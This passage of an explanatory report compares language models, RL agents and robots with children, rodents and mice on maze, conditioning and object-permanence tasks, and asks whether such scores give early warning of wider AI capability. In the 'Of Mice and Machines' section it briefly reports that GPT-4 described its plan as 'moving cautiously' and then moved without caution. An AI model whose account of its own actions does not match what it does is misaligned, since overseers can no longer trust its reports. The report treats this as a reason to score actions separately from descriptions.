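The children's estimated odds of passing (the ratio of passes to failures) were about 47 times those of an agent that moved randomly. The odds were about 22 times the random agent's for Trrrrr and ironbar, 6.5 times for Dreamer-v3 and 6 times for the hand-coded agent. PPO's odds were not significantly different from the random agent's.

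The ratio of 47 compares odds rather than probabilities. On level 1, the statistical model gives the random agent odds of 0.048, or about a 4.6% chance of passing. Multiplying those odds by 47 gives 2.28, or about a 70% chance. A child was therefore about 15 times as likely to pass, and the paper's text is wrong to say 47 times. The model also treats each agent's advantage as the same on every level, but Trrrrr and ironbar beat the children on food retrieval and fell behind them on harder levels. A single number per agent can't show this difference, the one that matters most here, so some of the same researchers developed measurement layouts to estimate separate abilities.

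### Language models in the arena

Language models had no training in the arena, so testing them could show more clearly whether general knowledge carries over to it. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same 40 tasks that the children had played. Each model had three attempts at each task, or 12 per level.

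Each model controlled the ball by writing short scripts with three commands. Go moved the ball a chosen distance, Turn rotated it by a chosen angle, and Think let the model describe the scene and plan without moving. After each script, the model received one new image and its remaining health, which falls with time and rises with food. It could see the full history of the current task but nothing from earlier tasks.

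All three models passed some tests on the two easiest levels. They occasionally succeeded on levels 5, 6 and 8, and almost never on the hardest levels. They did worse than the children on every level and never did better than the ten best competition agents. They roughly matched those agents on levels 3, 8, 9 and 10, but only because both groups scored near the bottom of the scale.

With so few attempts, the results can't show small differences between the models. A model with a 20% chance of passing each attempt would fail all 12 about 7% of the time. The attempts also repeat the same four tasks, so they provide less evidence than attempts at 12 different tasks would.

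In a second experiment, the researchers added a worked example to the prompt, meant to match the children's video. It included pictures of the objects and a sequence of scripts that completed a practice level. The researchers tried it only on levels 1 to 3, because scores on later levels were too low to reveal a change. Overall, the example made no clear difference. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3 and reached the lower part of the children's range on level 3. Claude got slightly worse on level 1 and better on level 2, while Gemini got worse on levels 2 and 3.

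Mecattaf and colleagues conclude that the models may lack some of the physical common sense that children have. The comparison with children is real evidence of a gap in performance, but the interface could explain a lot of it:

- **Steering.** Competition agents and children could correct their course at every step. A language model had to choose a distance and an angle in advance, and the models often lined up almost correctly and then drove just past the food. The prompt even told them not to turn by less than 25 degrees. If food is 20 units away and 12 degrees to one side, driving straight ahead misses it by about four units, so a model that followed the advice needed two turns to aim properly, such as 42 degrees towards the food and 30 degrees back.
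- **Vision.** A model saw nothing while a script was running. If it turned round by 180 degrees, it could miss food that it had swept past halfway. This is a serious problem for tests of object permanence, where the agent is supposed to watch the food disappear.
- **Number of moves.** To limit costs, the researchers allowed at most 30 scripts per task. A model that needed several scripts to line up with each piece of food could run out before it finished, especially when there were many pieces.
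- **Learning.** The children played all 40 tasks in a row and could get used to the controls. The models began each task as if it were their first.

The prompt also gave the models hints that would make a pass harder to interpret. It included an instruction to collect yellow balls before green ones, which nearly gives away the answer to a delayed gratification task. A model that waited for the yellow ball might have been following instructions. It also included a warning about transparent walls, so a model that went round one would not have had to discover it as an animal does.

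The Testbed includes easy tests as checks on the harder ones. If a model sometimes can't reach a ball in an open arena, its failure to find a ball behind a wall doesn't show that it lacks object permanence. Mecattaf and colleagues accept that poor navigation may explain such failures, and suggest training models on simple navigation first or letting them act at every frame. Until someone tries this, the best-supported conclusion is that these three models couldn't control a simulated ball well with this set of commands.

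### Newer models and real animals

No published study appears to have tested language models from 2025 or 2026 on the Testbed. The three models in the 2024 study are several generations old, so their scores shouldn't be used to judge current systems. Newer models might do much better because they reason better about pictures, but they might still fail to reach the ball if they had to steer with the same coarse commands.

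A new run would also have to account for the tests now being public. After the competition, the organisers published all 900, along with recordings of how the entrants solved them. A model trained on large amounts of internet data may have seen some of this material. Crosby and colleagues planned a new hidden set for that reason. In *Articulated Animal AI*, Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024) built a successor that generates its tests at random and holds some back for future evaluations, but they haven't published scores for any agent.

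Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz replace the ball with a four-legged body that has eight joints, because they consider the original agent too simple and unrealistic. The new body makes the arena more like an animal's world, but it also means an agent can fail a test because it moves poorly. They had to add an easier level in which the agent just learns to walk to food directly in front of it. An agent that falls over on the way to a hidden object will score zero for object permanence, even if it understands that the object is still there.

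There also seem to be no published results for non-human animals in the Animal-AI arena, although its tests are based on animal research. Beyret and colleagues wrote that nematodes could solve some of the easier tests and only animals such as crows and chimpanzees could solve the hardest. Those comparisons rest on experiments with real mazes, tubes and food. The children's trouble with the hook tasks shows why such results can't serve as reference scores for the virtual versions.

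University of St Andrews' *Chimpanzees master VR to find hidden fruit* (2022) reports that six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo used a touchscreen to move through a virtual environment other than Animal-AI. They learned to find a distant tree with fruit under it, even from new starting points. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues suggest giving animals the Animal-AI tasks by touchscreen, joystick or virtual reality, or building a physical copy of the arena. A chimpanzee that failed a task on a touchscreen might only have been bad at steering. Testing it on open arenas with visible food would help to tell the difference, as it would for a language model.

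## How AI systems compare with rodents on maze and conditioning tasks

The Animal-AI arena has no animal results for comparison, but rodent experiments have produced decades of them. An AI researcher can copy a rat maze, run a model through it and compare the model's score with the rat's. In 2026, the best language models surpassed a set of rodent reference scores on nine such tasks. These results don't establish that the models have a rat's abilities, because a model can reach the same score in a different way, and some of the tests gave the models help that rats don't get.

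### Nine rodent experiments as text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine classic experiments into text games. Five are mazes. In the Morris water maze, for example, a mouse swims in a pool until it finds a platform hidden under the surface, and in the Barnes maze it looks for the one hole of twelve that lets it escape. The other four test whether an animal can press the right lever for food, cross a box to avoid a shock, come to prefer a chamber where it has had rewards, and pick the item it has not just seen.

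Bugaud told thirteen language models, in every task, to maximise reward, repeat whatever earned it, keep track of position and test hypotheses. The models had to learn on their own what earned reward. At each turn, a model received a picture of the apparatus drawn in text characters, with hash signs for walls and an arrow for its own position. It replied with up to eight moves (forward, turn left, turn right or stay) and up to 500 characters of notes to itself.

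The three kinds of display were a map of the whole apparatus, a cropped map centred on the model, and a rough first-person view. The score for each task is the model's success rate with its best display, and the overall score is the average over the nine tasks.

| | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% |
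| Rodent reference | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (best model with downloadable weights) | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
| Random moves | 38.0% |
| Q-learning table | 31.2% |

Random moves earn nearly half of the rodent score, so a model can pass many trials by moving at random. The last row shows a simple learning program that keeps a table of how well each move has worked in each situation. It does worse than random overall because it fails every maze, although it gets 98% on the lever task and 100% on shock avoidance. The rats' reference score on shock avoidance is only 70%, but the program's higher score doesn't show that it has a rat's mind, or even a rat's understanding of danger.

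### The radial arm maze and the shuttle box

The rodent reference scores all fall between 70% and 90%. The models' scores vary much more from task to task, as two tasks show most clearly.

In this version of the radial arm maze, only four of the eight arms contain food, and the subject has to collect it all. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 100% of trials and Opus 4.6 in 90%, compared with 70% for the rodents. No downloadable model did better than 10%, and GPT-4.1 scored zero.

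The models' notes make the 100% score hard to interpret, because a rat has to remember which arms it has visited, whereas a model can write them down. The text version also has no explicit penalty for going back into an empty arm, while the rodent figure counts only trials without such errors. Still, the weaker models had the same notes and failed, so using them well takes some ability. Opus 4.7 can evidently keep a record and act on it over a long trial, which is a useful skill but a different one from remembering arms without a record.

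The shuttle box has two compartments. A signal warns that a shock is coming, and the animal can avoid the shock by crossing to the other side in time. In the text version, the signal is a piece of text and the shock is a negative reward. Most of the leading companies' models avoided the shock in only 10 to 40% of trials, and the best of them, Haiku 4.5, did so in 60%. The much weaker Qwen2.5-VL-32B avoided it in 95%. Since Opus 4.7 scored no more than 60% on this task, it must have averaged more than 90% on the other eight to reach its overall score of 86.7%.

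Bugaud suggests that the stronger models may be more cautious about acting while the rewards are unclear. Another possible explanation is the interface, since a model that has already chosen eight moves can't react to a signal that comes on after the second. But Qwen2.5-VL-32B had the same interface, so this can't be the full explanation. Rerunning the task with one move per turn would help separate the two explanations.

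Activity could matter too, because a constantly moving subject will sometimes cross at the right time by luck. In *Heterogeneity in signaled active avoidance learning*, Galatzer-Levy, Moscarello and colleagues (2014) trained 267 rats in shuttle boxes and found that the fastest learners also crossed more often between signals on the first day. Researchers could count the models' crossings between signals too, since a model that crosses just as often without a signal hasn't learned what the signal means.

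Between 16% and 20% of the same rats never learned to avoid the shock. Earlier experiments had found that such rats freeze more when they hear the warning, and that damage to part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, reduces the freezing and lets them avoid the shock. They had apparently learned what the warning meant, but freezing stopped them from acting on it. There is no evidence of anything similar in a language model that doesn't move, so a rat and a model may get equally low scores for different reasons.

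### Where the rodent figures come from

Bugaud estimated the rodent reference scores from published learning curves rather than testing any rodents. The original experiments often measured something other than success. Water-maze researchers, for example, recorded how far a mouse swam. Bugaud therefore had to decide what would count as success in the text version and then estimate how often trained rodents would have achieved it. The paper fairly describes the results as order-of-magnitude reference points, but that description is hard to reconcile with statements that a model has exceeded them by two or three percentage points.

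The shuttle-box figure shows how much depends on these decisions. It comes from a 2015 paper by Lalanza, Sanchez-Roige and colleagues, *Long-term moderate treadmill exercise promotes stress-coping strategies in male and female rats*. They trained some rats on a treadmill for 32 weeks, put others on a treadmill that didn't move, and left a third group alone. All the rats then had 150 shuttle-box trials over five days.

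| Group | Shocks avoided, males | Shocks avoided, females |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 53% | 67% |
| Stationary treadmill | 58% | 78% |
| Moving treadmill | 70% | 79% |

Bugaud's 70% is for males that had exercised for 32 weeks. The reference scores are supposed to show performance at the end of training, but this figure averages all five days, including the first, when the rats were still learning. The same males avoided about 82% of shocks on the third day and stayed near that level. By the fourth day, all three groups of females were avoiding at least 90%.

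The overall rodent reference would be 77.0% if the shuttle box figure were 53%, and 81.7% if it were 95%, roughly what the females reached. The higher reference would put Sonnet 4.6 below the rodents instead of above them, and the shuttle box is only one of the nine figures. The software's download page, PyPI's *CheeseBench*, lists the same nine percentages as the paper but credits five of them to different studies than the paper does. Five exact matches suggest that the percentages are only loosely tied to any particular data, although different experiments can agree.

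A group's average can also differ from the performance of almost every animal in it. In the experiments by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, the average curve rose gradually, but most individual rats improved suddenly, on different days. A group could avoid 70% of shocks on average because four-fifths of its rats avoid nearly 90% and the rest avoid almost none. A model that avoids 70% would match the group's average without behaving like either kind of rat.

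The rodents also trained for several days or weeks before reaching their reference level, whereas each model had a single run, which puts the models at a disadvantage. But the models' training data probably included descriptions of these experiments, since the water maze and the radial maze appear in many articles and textbooks.

### The visible platform

The water maze tests spatial memory because the mouse can't see the platform and has to locate it from landmarks around the pool. In Bugaud's text version, a symbol on the map marks the platform. A short program that looks for goal symbols and computes the shortest route to them succeeds every time without learning. Bugaud's star maze also has a visible goal marker, although the goal is hidden in the original experiment.

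As Bugaud argues, a language model still has to learn what the symbol means, but once it has guessed, it only needs to read a map. In real water mazes, researchers use a visible platform as a control, to check that an animal can see and swim and is trying to escape. A mouse that passes only this control hasn't shown any spatial memory. For the same reason, the models' water-maze scores aren't evidence of spatial memory, and neither is the part of the overall score that depends on them.

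Researchers could fix this by removing the symbol and letting the model find the platform by bumping into it. They could then take the platform away and see where the model searches, as experimenters usually do at the end of the animal version. A mouse that remembers where the platform was swims back and forth over that spot.

### How much the interface matters

Bugaud reran the tasks with Qwen2.5-VL-7B under different settings. Its overall score ranged from 20.0% to 57.0%, although it was the same model throughout.

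The model scored lowest when asked for 16 moves at a time, because it had to choose most of them without seeing the results of the earlier ones. It scored 51.9% with four moves at a time and 28.9% with one. It scored highest when shown only its latest exchange. When shown the last ten, it scored 26.7%, perhaps because old observations distracted it from its notes. A model's score can thus more than double through changes that don't affect what a rat would have to know. The language models that kept driving past the food in the Animal-AI arena may have had a similar problem.

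Some of the differences are probably noise, though. Three of the reruns, each with 135 trials, used what should have been identical default settings, and they scored 31.1%, 45.9% and 46.7%. If the trials were independent, two such runs would differ by 15 points or more only about 1% of the time. Either the runs differed in some unreported way or the trials within a run were not independent. This second explanation would apply if, for example, a model wrote down a wrong idea early on and followed it for the rest of the task.

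This undermines the paper's finding that asking the model to reason step by step makes it perform worse. With step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 31.9%, well below the 46.7% that Bugaud compares it with but slightly above the lowest of the three default runs. The effect of history length is more convincing because scores fell steadily as the history grew, by 30 points in total.

Bugaud accepts that the benchmark measures a model together with its interface. Rodent scores also depend on the apparatus. Researchers found this effect in pigeons, which performed poorly in a radial maze but well after minor changes to it. Saying that a model has passed the rodent level therefore leaves out both the model's interface and the rodents' apparatus.

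### The margin of error

Each of the leading companies' models had ten trials per task with each display, apart from GPT-4.1, which had three. With one display chosen for each task, the score of Opus 4.7 is therefore based on 90 trials, and 86.7% is 78 successes. The usual way to put a margin of error around such a figure, which Bugaud also uses, is the Wilson interval:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

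Here p is the success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.867 and n = 90, the interval runs from about 78% to 92%. It just includes the rodent reference of 78.9%, even if we treat that reference as exact. The other three models that scored above the reference are closer to it.

A second problem is that choosing the best display inflates a model's score. Suppose a model's true success rate on a task is 70% with every display. In a set of ten trials, it has a 15% chance of getting nine or ten right. If it completes one set with each of three displays, the chance that at least one set goes that well is 38%. The best of the three sets has 8.2 successes on average, so the model's reported score would average 82%, 12 points above its true rate.

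A model with a true rate of 75% on every task would average about 86%, nearly the same as Opus 4.7, although it would be below the rodent reference. The inflation for Opus 4.7 is probably smaller, because its performance was close to perfect on several tasks, which left little room for luck to raise its scores. Some displays may also suit it better, in which case choosing them is a legitimate way to find out what it can do, although the rodents were not scored on the best of three mazes.

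According to Bugaud, using only the map of the whole apparatus lowers the scores by about 5 to 15 points. That would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, which could be above or below the rodents. The best models of early 2026 seem to have scored in the same range as the rodent estimates on these text versions, but the evidence is too weak to say that they were ahead.

More trials would narrow the interval, but to learn how the models succeed, researchers have to watch what the subjects do on the way to the reward.

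### Mice and agents under threat

Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, compared mice with a reinforcement learning agent on a task that involves danger. Eight thirsty mice had to cross a hexagonal arena full of obstacles to reach water, while a robot hunted them and blew a puff of air at any mouse it caught. The researchers trained the agent in a simulated copy of the task, where it gained one point for reaching the goal and lost one for being caught. Like the mice, the agent could locate the robot only when the robot was in view.

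The agent's success rate was close to that of the mice, with the agent reaching the goal uncaught in about 80% of runs compared with 86% for the mice.

The agent behaved very differently from the mice. The mice used 77% of the arena, the agent used 21%, and the places they visited overlapped by 20.9%. About 70% of the mice's runs kept close to the walls, and none of the agent's did. Mice often paused at the entrance or behind an obstacle when they couldn't see the robot, while the agent headed straight for the goal. A mouse would avoid the robot after a single puff of air, but the agent usually needed several.

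Han and colleagues describe this as a lack of self-preservation. A simpler explanation is that the agent's penalty for being caught was only as large as its reward for reaching the goal, so a short, risky route could be a sensible choice. The researchers made the two equal because water and air puffs are both mild, but the mice may have feared the robot far more than they disliked the air puff. If so, the difference in behavior reflects how bad being caught was for each subject, and is weak evidence of how well either could plan.

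The researchers then changed the agent in two ways. They multiplied the penalty for being caught by 200 when the agent learned from past runs, and they made it wary of situations where a lot depends on the next move. Such an agent learns by comparing its expectations with a target, which became:

target = r + γ × (Q − α × variance of Q)

r is the reward it has just received, Q is its estimate of the reward still to come, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The variance measures how much Q differs between the moves available in the next position, and α sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three moves in the open are worth 0.9, 0.9 and −0.9, because the last leads to the robot, while all three moves behind a wall are worth 0.5. The original agent looks at the best move and prefers the open, by 0.9 to 0.5. The variance in the open is 0.72, so with α = 1 its value falls to 0.18, and the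 agent stays behind the wall.

| | Mice | Original agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the places mice visited | | 20.9% | 86.1% |
| Runs that began with a pause | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average length of a run, in steps | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |

The modified agent moved much more like a mouse, though it still used the walls less. The overlap measures only which places the two visited, not how often or in what order. The researchers designed the changes to produce this behaviour, so the resemblance is weak evidence that mice use a similar calculation. The result does show that the agent's recklessness was easy to change and not a fixed limit of such systems.

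Han and colleagues also ran a few trials with GPT-4. Its output described the plan as "moving cautiously towards the goal," but it then moved without any visible caution. There were too few trials to estimate reliably how often language models do this, but the mismatch is a good reason to score a model's actions separately from its descriptions of them.

### People, mice and AI in the same maze

Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* that two species can also have matching scores but behave differently. They started from an earlier experiment in which mice explored a maze in complete darkness. The maze's corridors forked repeatedly, and only one of its many dead ends had water. The researchers built a virtual version for people, who could see only one and a half tiles ahead.

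In an hour, people collected an average of 16.4 rewards in the maze, and mice collected 18.6. In both species, about 30% of subjects showed a sudden insight, after which they found their way much more efficiently. On their first trip, both returned home faster than they had found the reward. People took 6.4 minutes to reach it and 1.8 to return, while mice took 8.1 and 4.5.

Judged by rewards alone, people performed at the level of mice. But people mostly stopped exploring once they knew the way, while mice kept exploring. Some people were slowed down by following the walls, a maze-solving trick they already knew. A test on which people and mice score the same doesn't measure everything that separates them. An AI system that collected 17 rewards an hour would match both, but its score wouldn't show which of them it resembled, if either.

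The two AI systems did not get that far. One was a deep Q-network, which learns by trial and error how much reward each action is likely to bring. The other was o1-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. At first they could detect only what was directly in front of them, behind them, and to their left and right, and neither collected any rewards. These conditions were not quite the same as those the people and mice had, although Guimarães and colleagues say they were. A mouse in the dark can feel how far it has walked and which way it has turned. Without that information, one fork looks like another, and a system that acts only on what it currently detects has no basis for going left at one fork and right at the next.

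When the researchers added coordinates and a compass direction, the Q-network found the best route, though it needed 100,000 steps, which took one minute of computing. The o1-mini model collected a few rewards in 600 steps, fewer than people or mice did. Those steps took about seven hours and cost $15, and the run ended there because the full history no longer fitted into the model's input. Mice are clearly better at learning from little experience, but which learner is faster depends on whether speed is measured in steps or in time.

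### The Mouse vs. AI competition

*Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition that came closer to a fair match by giving mice and artificial agents the same virtual world. A mouse with its head held still runs on a floating ball in front of three screens, which show a landscape with trees, grass and moving shadows. It gets water if it reaches a grey object within five seconds. Mice took about 13 training sessions to become experts, defined as succeeding in 70% of trials at the full distance.

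Teams trained agents on the same task, in clear conditions and in fog. The organisers then tested the agents in both, and in three kinds of visual disturbance that they had kept secret. An agent's score is the average of its mean success rate and its success rate in its worst condition. Because the worst condition counts separately, an agent can't win if it does very well in clear conditions but fails completely in another condition.

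The organisers expected the mice to be hard to beat. Their first agents often failed when the view changed, while mice kept succeeding. In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) report a winning score of 95.4%, which combines the agent's mean score of 96.8% with its score of 94% in the worst condition. Both are well above the 70% required of an expert mouse in clear conditions.

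This result doesn't show that the agent sees better than a mouse. A mouse may miss the target because it is no longer thirsty or has slipped on the ball, while thirst and tiredness don't affect the agent's performance. The agent also practised for 1.75 million steps and had trained in fog, whereas the mice first encountered every disturbance in the test.

The team's agent processes images with a network of only two layers. A 24-layer network succeeded 81% of the time by the first measure and 51% by the second, apparently because it had memorised details of the training scenes. The biggest improvement to the small network came from automatically rescaling the brightness of each image, which raised its worst result from 88% to 94%. Rescaling is good engineering, and mouse eyes also adjust to light, but it fixes a particular weakness and won't necessarily make the agent better at a different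 visual task.

The second part of the competition compared activity in the agents' networks with activity in the mice's brains. The organisers had recorded tens of thousands of neurons in the brains' visual areas while the mice did the task. They showed each agent what the mice had seen and tested how well a simple formula could predict the neurons' activity from the network's. The score is the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity, so 1 would be a perfect match.

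The winner, also from Pham and colleagues, scored 0.152. A version of the small network that won the first part scored 0.145 and came 13th. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activity. Recordings of single neurons are noisy, so even a perfect model of the mouse's vision would score well below 1, but these agents probably scored far below a perfect model.

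Pham and colleagues conclude that robust behaviour needs a simple network, while brain-like activity needs a deep one. The scores for brain-like activity are too close together to support this. Different training stages of the same deep network scored from 0.147 to 0.152, and the small network's score was almost as close to the lowest of these as they were to each other. The results support only the more modest conclusion that an agent can succeed in 94% of trials in its worst condition while its internal activity predicts very little of the activity of a mouse's visual neurons.

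## Do animal-task scores give early warning of wider capability?

A score can predict something without measuring what its name suggests. Miners took canaries underground because carbon monoxide overcame the birds before it overcame the men. An animal task might be useful in the same way. The text version of the water maze is a poor test of spatial memory, but if models always passed it a year before they could run a research project unsupervised, it would still give useful early warning of that ability.

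### What an alarm has to do

A leading indicator has to meet four conditions. Someone must fix the threshold before seeing the results, since it is nearly always possible to find one afterwards that models crossed at a convenient time. The score must cross that threshold early enough for people to act. There must be few false alarms, and few capabilities that arrive without any alarm. The last three can be written as quantities:

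lead time = date the capability arrives − date the score crosses the threshold

false-alarm rate = crossings with no capability after them ÷ all crossings

miss rate = capabilities with no crossing before them ÷ all capabilities

The waiting period also needs to be set in advance, because AI keeps improving and almost any alarm will look right to someone who waits long enough. In an extreme case, the table-learning program in Bugaud's rodent tests used a technique from 1989 and beat the rodents' reference scores for pressing a lever and avoiding shocks. An alarm triggered by the first rodent-level score on any single task could therefore have gone off more than 30 years before language models wrote useful software.

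It also takes many cases to show that an indicator rarely misses. Suppose it has given warning before each of n capabilities. At the usual 5% level, the lowest hit rate that still fits this record is:

lowest plausible hit rate = 0.05^(1/n)

Three successes out of three are compatible with a true hit rate of only 37%, and ten out of ten with 74%. AI has produced few capabilities important enough to count, so even a perfect record would leave a lot of doubt about the true rate.

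An animal-task score is useful as an early warning of a capability only if it improves on a forecast made from that capability's own past scores. It isn't enough for the two to rise together, because most AI scores rose between 2024 and 2026, so almost any two of them correlate.

### Rodent scores beside mathematics, software and freelance work

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-known series of dated scores for software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

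The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such projects are fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole professions.

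In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Progress in research mathematics came later. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that an OpenAI model had solved or made progress on 372 problems.

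The table puts these dates beside the animal results. It lists rodent scores and time horizons under each model's release date, although the tests were run later. The freelance scores up to mid-2026 come from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and the last score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

| Date | Animal references | Wider capability |
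|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Three language models score below children on every level of the Animal-AI tests | |
| July 2025 | | Gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad |
| October 2025 | | Best agent completes 2.5% of freelance projects |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 scores 75.6% on the rodent tasks (reference 78.9%), and GPT-5.2-Codex scores 82.2% | GPT-5.2 has a time horizon of 6.6 hours |
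| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 scores 82.2% on the rodent tasks | Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours and completes 4.2% of freelance projects |
| Mid-2026 | | Claude Fable 5 completes 16.1% of freelance projects |
| October 2026 | | OpenAI model solves or makes progress on 372 mathematics problems |
| November 2026 | | Claude Fable 5.2 completes 41.3% of freelance projects |

GPT-5.2 is a difficult case for using rodent-level performance as an early warning of wider capability. It still fell short of a rat on the rodent measure, but it had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person six and a half hours. Another model from the same company had reached gold-medal standard in mathematics five months earlier.

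But the same table can also make the rodent tasks look like an early warning. If GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to cross the reference, in December 2025, it did so five months after the olympiad mathematics result, but ten months before the research mathematics result and eleven months before an agent completed 40% of the freelance projects. Whether the rodent score leads or lags depends on which achievement it is supposed to predict. Nobody named one beforehand, so neither the lead nor the lag tests whether the score gives early warning. This isn't a criticism of the benchmark, because Bugaud didn't offer the reference as an alarm.

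### How much of the lag is real?

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 68 of 90 trials (75.6%), three fewer than the 71 needed to match the rodents. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 74. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2's success rate runs from about 66% to 83%, so the model may already have been at the rodent level.

The date of the crossing also depends on the scoring rule. Bugaud estimates that counting only the full map, instead of each model's best display, would put GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.6 between 67% and 77%, below the rodents. A warning is hard to act on if the crossing happens in December under one reasonable rule and not at all under another.

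A more basic problem is that a model may be able to pass a test before anyone gives it the test. The first version of Bugaud's paper, from April 2026, covered six models with downloadable weights. The best scored 52.6%, and Bugaud concluded that such models were still well below rodents. That was a fair summary of those six, but GPT-5.2-Codex had already been out for about four months, and it appeared only in the revised version, along with the other leading companies' models. Anyone relying on the first scores for early warning would have concluded that there was plenty of time.

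The first pass could also have come much earlier than December 2025. Of the leading companies' models that Bugaud tested, only GPT-4.1 came from the first half of 2025. It scored 55.6%, but it wasn't built for long reasoning, and stronger models from that spring have no rodent score. One of them might have passed before the Olympiad results in July. The gap is even wider for the Animal-AI tests, which apparently have had no published language-model scores since Mecattaf and colleagues' in 2024.

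Researchers could close these gaps by running a fixed set of animal tasks on every important model when it is released. METR's experience suggests that this takes sustained effort. Each of its evaluations involves about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks of work, and in May 2026 METR still had no time horizon for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Text mazes take less work to run, so their results could at least cover more models.

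To be useful as early warning, animal-task scores would have to improve on forecasts made by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 3.6 hours on METR's current tasks. METR had estimated that horizons double about every seven months, which would put a 12-hour model in August 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR's later estimate, a doubling every 4.3 months, would have predicted late March 2026. In the autumn of 2025, forecasters would therefore have benefited from evidence about which doubling time was right. Animal-task scores might have provided some if anyone had been collecting them for each model, but there is no sign that they would have.

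### A separate line of progress in physical action?

Animal tasks and software tasks may not belong to the same sequence, though the comparison so far assumes they do. Moravec observed that perception and movement are harder for machines than reasoning. This suggests that low animal-task scores in 2026 could be an accurate measure of how well AI acts in a physical world, rather than a delayed measure of general progress. Text mazes are little help in deciding this, because a model can pass them without seeing or moving anything.

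Robots are a better test. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, October 2026) presents eight tasks in simulated homes, some based on classic studies of infants. It tested five robot policies, which are programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. None of the policies had practiced the tasks.

| Task | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Pick up an object surrounded by clutter | 18.0% |
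| Pick up an object hidden under others | 14.0% |
| Pack objects that are surrounded by clutter | 12.1% |
| Pack objects that are covered by others | 14.2% |
| Pick up an object by the right part, such as a pan by its handle | 26.6% |
| Stack blocks with larger ones underneath | 0.2% |
| Take an object out of a closed container | 0% |
| Lift the mug that hides a ball | 0.3% |

The last task tests object permanence. Two upside-down mugs hang above a surface, with a ball under one of them. The robot gets a moment to look, the mugs drop, and it has to lift the one covering the ball. Two policies succeeded in 3 of 1,000 trials and the other three in none.

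Guru and colleagues blame the policies' inability to use what they saw earlier. This can't be the whole explanation if the robots were trying to lift a mug, because a robot with no memory could still guess. The best policy picked an object out of clutter 18% of the time. A robot that lifted a mug that often, and chose between the two mugs at random, would succeed in 9% of trials, but the robots scored 0.3%. Either they almost never managed to lift a mug, or they didn't reach for one once the ball was out of sight, just as young infants don't reach for hidden objects. A version with transparent mugs would help to separate these explanations. Until someone runs it, the score is good evidence that these robots can't do the task, but we can't infer much from it about what they remember.

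Elsewhere in the benchmark, part of the weakness lay in seeing what was going on, which a better arm wouldn't fix. With five or more objects near the target, every policy's success rate fell by over half, mostly because the robot reached for the wrong object. Guru and colleagues also asked vision-language models to watch recordings and judge whether the robot had succeeded. The models were unreliable too, although this task requires no movement.

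Video models don't control an arm, so poor motor control can't explain their failures. Zhang, Yu and colleagues gave 14 video models the first half of an animated scene and asked them to generate the rest (*Training Object Permanence in World Models*, September 2026). In some scenes, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and should come out on the other side with the same size and colour. Other scenes test solidity, such as whether a ball stops at a gap too small for it. Infants seem to represent hidden objects by three and a half months, but video models still make objects vanish, reappear in impossible places or pass through barriers.

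Twenty people compared the models' videos in pairs, without knowing which model had made which. Zhang and colleagues turned their choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The top two commercial models tied at 1,723.6. Third, at 1,679.5, came a fairly small model that Zhang and colleagues had trained themselves. A difference of 44 points means that the higher-rated model should win about 56% of comparisons:

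expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−44/400)) ≈ 0.56

These ratings rank the models against one another and can't show whether any of them has reached the infants' level. The third-placed model's developers trained it on scenes from the same 150 scene-generating programs that produced the test, with 10,000 examples from each. This is a sensible way to make a better video model, but it also shows how a developer could raise an object-permanence score in one round of training without the system improving at anything else. A warning of wider capability based on that score would then be false.

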